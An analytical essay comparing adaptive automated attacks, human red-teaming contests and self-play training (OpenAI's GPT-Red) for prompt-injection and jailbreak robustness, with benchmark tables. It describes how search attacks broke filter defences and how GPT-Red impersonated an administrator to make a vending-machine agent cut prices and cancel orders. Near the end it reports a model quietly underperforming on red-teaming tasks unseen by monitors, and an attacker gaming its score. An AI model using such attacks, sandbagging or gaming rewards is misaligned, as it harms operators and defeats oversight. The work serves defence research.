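An adaptive attack is one developed against the particular defence under test, using feedback from it. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds. Each repeated a loop of writing candidate attacks, trying them on the defended system, scoring the results and using the best attacks to write the next batch. In the search method, one language model rewrote promising attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail wouldn't show which failures came close. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model also learned from its scores. The third method used the target model's gradients, and the fourth was a contest for human attackers.

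The table shows how seven of the defences did against the search method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. Each ASR is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
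|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
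| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so a filter that did nothing would also have scored perfectly. The search broke the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. It was allowed many more tries than the fixed attack but seldom needed them all. Against Gemini, the first successful attack took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

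PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but it cut the agent's task completion from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, add no robustness. That is fair for Gemini, but Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The search's results vary a lot from run to run, so luck may explain some of this difference, though probably not all of it across about 80 scenarios.

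Three of the other five defences are most relevant to recorded attacks because their developers fine-tuned models on collections of attack examples. Meta SecAlign's developers reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker had an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison included Circuit Breakers under the label RR. People did far better than automated attacks in that comparison, partly because nobody had adapted the automated attacks to the defence.

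The last two defences did no better. The ASR was 98% against RPO, a safety prompt that a program optimises to resist known attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text. The attacker found text that passed this check but switched the model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy.

These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. For instance, the search received each filter's confidence score, and the team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Knowing how the defence worked helped but wasn't essential. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge.

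### Human contestants and automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the contestants' combined attack success rate (ASR) was 100% and the search's was 69%. The contestants also needed fewer queries. However, hundreds of people might have worked on a scenario that the search attempted only once, and several independent searches would probably have broken more scenarios.

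Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The search was therefore already about as good as a committed individual, while the crowd benefited from having many people with different ideas.

The number of queries is a poor measure of effort, as Nasr and colleagues point out, because a person takes much longer to write each attack than a program does. Success rates per submission are also hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, although a filter that only blocks text can't make a model easier to hijack. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Players earned more points for shorter attacks, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, so they had good reason to keep trimming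 and resubmitting an attack that already worked. Anyone who trains on these records will probably find many shortened copies of the same attack.

### What replay measures

A model that resists a recorded attack on replay may have learned to resist that kind of manipulation in general, or only to recognise that particular attack. Suppose a company trains two vending-machine agents on 500 recorded attack emails, each of which disguises an instruction to lower a price as a correction from a supplier. One agent learns to ignore price corrections from suppliers, and the other learns to take instructions about prices only from the owner. Both resist all 500 emails on replay. An attacker then hides the same instruction in a maintenance report, and only the first agent sets the price to zero.

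A model can benefit from memory even if its developer removes every test attack from the training data. Other training records may use the same templates, or the developer may have chosen among versions of the model by comparing their scores on replayed attacks. Recorded attacks also become less effective for reasons unrelated to memory. Many exploit quirks of the model they were written for. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks that worked on weak models rarely transferred to the strongest ones.

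A live attack avoids these problems because the attacker can drop whatever has stopped working. But its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a low ASR may only mean that the attacker was weak. A fair comparison of two models requires the same attacker, with the same number of tries against each.

### Training an attacker and defenders together

Image classifier researchers had already faced this problem. Nasr and colleagues recall that training a classifier on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new manipulations. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training did work, but it protected the classifier only against the kinds of attack used.

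*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied this idea to prompt injection and, to a lesser extent, to jailbreaks. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. It learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and the defenders improve by competing. Each round has seven steps.

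1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as finding a document, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of one tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
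5. The defender continues its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so refusing to do anything doesn't pay.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks matter because an attacker that learns from a score will exploit any fault in the scoring. One attacker trained by Nasr and colleagues earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but did not test the defence. GPT-Red may edit only text that a real attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page, and some tasks also limit the attack's length or format. For jailbreaks, the checks reject messages that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the attacker no new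 information.

Some label noise remains. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one example, a developer had banned certain symbols and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Training a defender to resist that request could teach it to refuse people who want an answer in their own language. Self-play therefore replaces disagreements among human raters with grader errors, and training rewards the attacker for finding those errors.

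Training an attacker against many defenders keeps its attacks varied. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. In one test, it attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

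#### The argument against human datasets

Wallace and colleagues argue that existing collections of attacks, whether from human red teamers, prompted models or real incidents, are too small. A model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, adds that human red-teaming exercises are slow and can't produce enough varied attacks for training.

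The size argument is convincing for a company that trains agents on thousands of kinds of task. The Arena had 41 scenarios, whereas OpenAI can turn its existing training tasks into attack scenarios by letting GPT-Red edit one tool's output. The evidence for overfitting is less specific to human data. Wallace and colleagues cite the results from Nasr and colleagues, but the three defences in that study that were trained on attacks used examples generated by programs. Their failures show the weakness of training on a fixed set of attacks, whether people or programs wrote it.

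Human attackers can adapt to a changing model too. In the 20-round study from 2021, human attacks made the best training data when researchers retrained the target after every round. Some of the benefit of self-play may therefore come from updating the target, with the machine attacker making this practical on a large scale.

### The evidence for self-play

The most direct test used a smaller model from the GPT-5 series and direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The team trained one defender against a frozen attacker (one that doesn't learn), another against a frozen attacker that could try out its attacks first, and a third by self-play. On held-out tests, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

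This is good evidence that a learning attacker is better than a frozen one. The experiment didn't include a defender trained on human attack logs, so it doesn't show how one would have done. The tests may also have favoured self-play. Wallace and colleagues evaluate direct prompt injection on six benchmarks, and five of these are built from attacks by their own automated attackers, mostly ones trained in the same way. The sixth is Tensor Trust, the collection of human attacks from the 2023 game.

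#### Replay and live attack on GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its main model family of July 2026. The team trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held out whole datasets and one type of task, agentic coding. After training, the model resisted more than 50% of the held-out attacks on every test and 89% on one. This was a large improvement, but many attacks still succeeded.

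GPT-5.6 did much better on human attacks from the Arena. It resisted every one when the team replayed them. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a grading error. GPT-Red then attacked the model live in a copy of the same scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, the flagship version, and in 3.32% and 2.94% against the cheaper Terra and Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

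A perfect replay score therefore didn't mean the model was secure in those scenarios. The gap was wider for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had already resisted 100% of known attacks delivered through connected apps, yet GPT-Red found working attacks against it.

The 3.77% is also a rate per query to the defender, so it can include drafts GPT-Red was only trying out. An attacker with 20 independent queries at that rate would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real queries aren't independent, so 54% is only a rough guide.

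The rate may also be too low because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had finished its own training before it was tested against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks during the test, but it hadn't learned from earlier attempts on that model. Han and colleagues, by contrast, trained a new attacker against each defended model in their work on consistency training. An attacker retrained against GPT-5.6, or one that takes a different approach from GPT-Red, might find more attacks that work.

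#### Were the Arena attacks new to the model?

Wallace and colleagues call the Arena attacks "held-out" but don't explain how they kept them out of training. OpenAI had access to many of the attacks, because it was one of the labs that received attack data from Dziemian and colleagues. Three OpenAI employees co-wrote the Arena paper, and one of them, Xiangyu Qi, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. The published description doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained on the attacks, though none of this shows that it did.

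The live test is some evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had only memorised the recorded texts should have been easy to break with new ones. However, the live attacks used the same scenarios, so a model that had seen those conversations in training might have learned to distrust any text in the one place where an attack could appear. The replay test was also not very demanding, since Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, had already resisted nearly all the attacks in the full Arena benchmark.

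Attacks collected after a model's training ends would settle the question. Gray Swan's later contest rounds could supply them, provided the organisers also write new scenarios.

#### How people compare with GPT-Red

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the Arena scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the defender, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The human figure is surprisingly low, given that contestants triggered about a third of the behaviours even on the most resistant model in the contest.

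The two percentages may measure different things. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average attack success rates, and found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack with no feedback. The 13% may therefore be the average success rate of individual human attacks, in which case the contestants together would have broken many more scenarios. GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the comparison doesn't show that it breaks more scenarios than a whole contest does.

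### What human attacks can add

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it hasn't tried. The training design makes such gaps likely because OpenAI's system chooses the task, the goal and the location of the attack, and GPT-Red can usually change only one tool's output or a few files. A person can notice that an agent also reads file names or calendar invitations from strangers, and attack through those.

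People and GPT-Red have also found some of the same attacks. OpenAI describes fake chain-of-thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's reasoning, as a new class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Contestants in the Arena also used fake reasoning. When people and a machine find the same attack separately, developers have more reason to think it exposes a real weakness and isn't just a quirk of the training set-up.

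Human attacks are also a useful outside check on self-play, where the attacker, the defenders and many of the graders may all come from one company's models and share the same blind spots. A model might also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

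A check is most needed for the kinds of attack that self-play training has covered least. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns than on other prompt injections. In line with this, the GPT-5.6 system card shows no clear gain against jailbreaks, with Sol performing about as well as GPT-5.5.

#### Combining the two

OpenAI already mixes human and machine attacks to some extent. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which check that a new model still resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Replaying old attacks is sensible here because the aim is to find out whether an old weakness has returned. The company has also turned internal red-teaming exercises into automated attackers that converse with the model and change strategy based on its answers. A recorded attack then supplies a strategy, and the automated attacker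 finds wording that works on the current model.

GPT-Red could use recorded attacks in a similar way. Wallace and colleagues found that it follows a strategy well when given a few examples or a general description. A developer could give it a new trick from a contest and ask for versions suited to hundreds of other tasks. WildTeaming did much the same with tactics from chat logs, but GPT-Red would also get feedback from the target.

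Astra's results suggest that training against automated attackers can also help against jailbreaks. In one OpenAI test, Astra refused most model-written jailbreaks that had worked on earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. On indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's queries and Astra resisted 99.79%. At those rates, at least one of 20 independent queries would succeed about 54% of the time against Sol and 4% of the time against Astra. These results are stronger evidence of general robustness than a replay score, but the held-out attackers were still OpenAI's own.

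It is harder to say how a developer should divide a budget between people and machines. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which at a hypothetical $1 an hour would cost more than 17 times the Arena's $40,000 prize fund. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the search had a different aim and the prize fund leaves out the organisers' work and contestants' many unpaid hours.

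A fair test would spend the same amount on new human attacks and on self-play, train a copy of the same model on each set, and have people who contributed to neither set attack both models. A third copy, trained on a mixture for the same total cost, would show whether human attacks add something that more self-play can't. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues ran this experiment. The comparison on 29 scenarios comes closest, but it measured how well people and programs find attacks, and the collection that breaks the most systems may not be the best for training.
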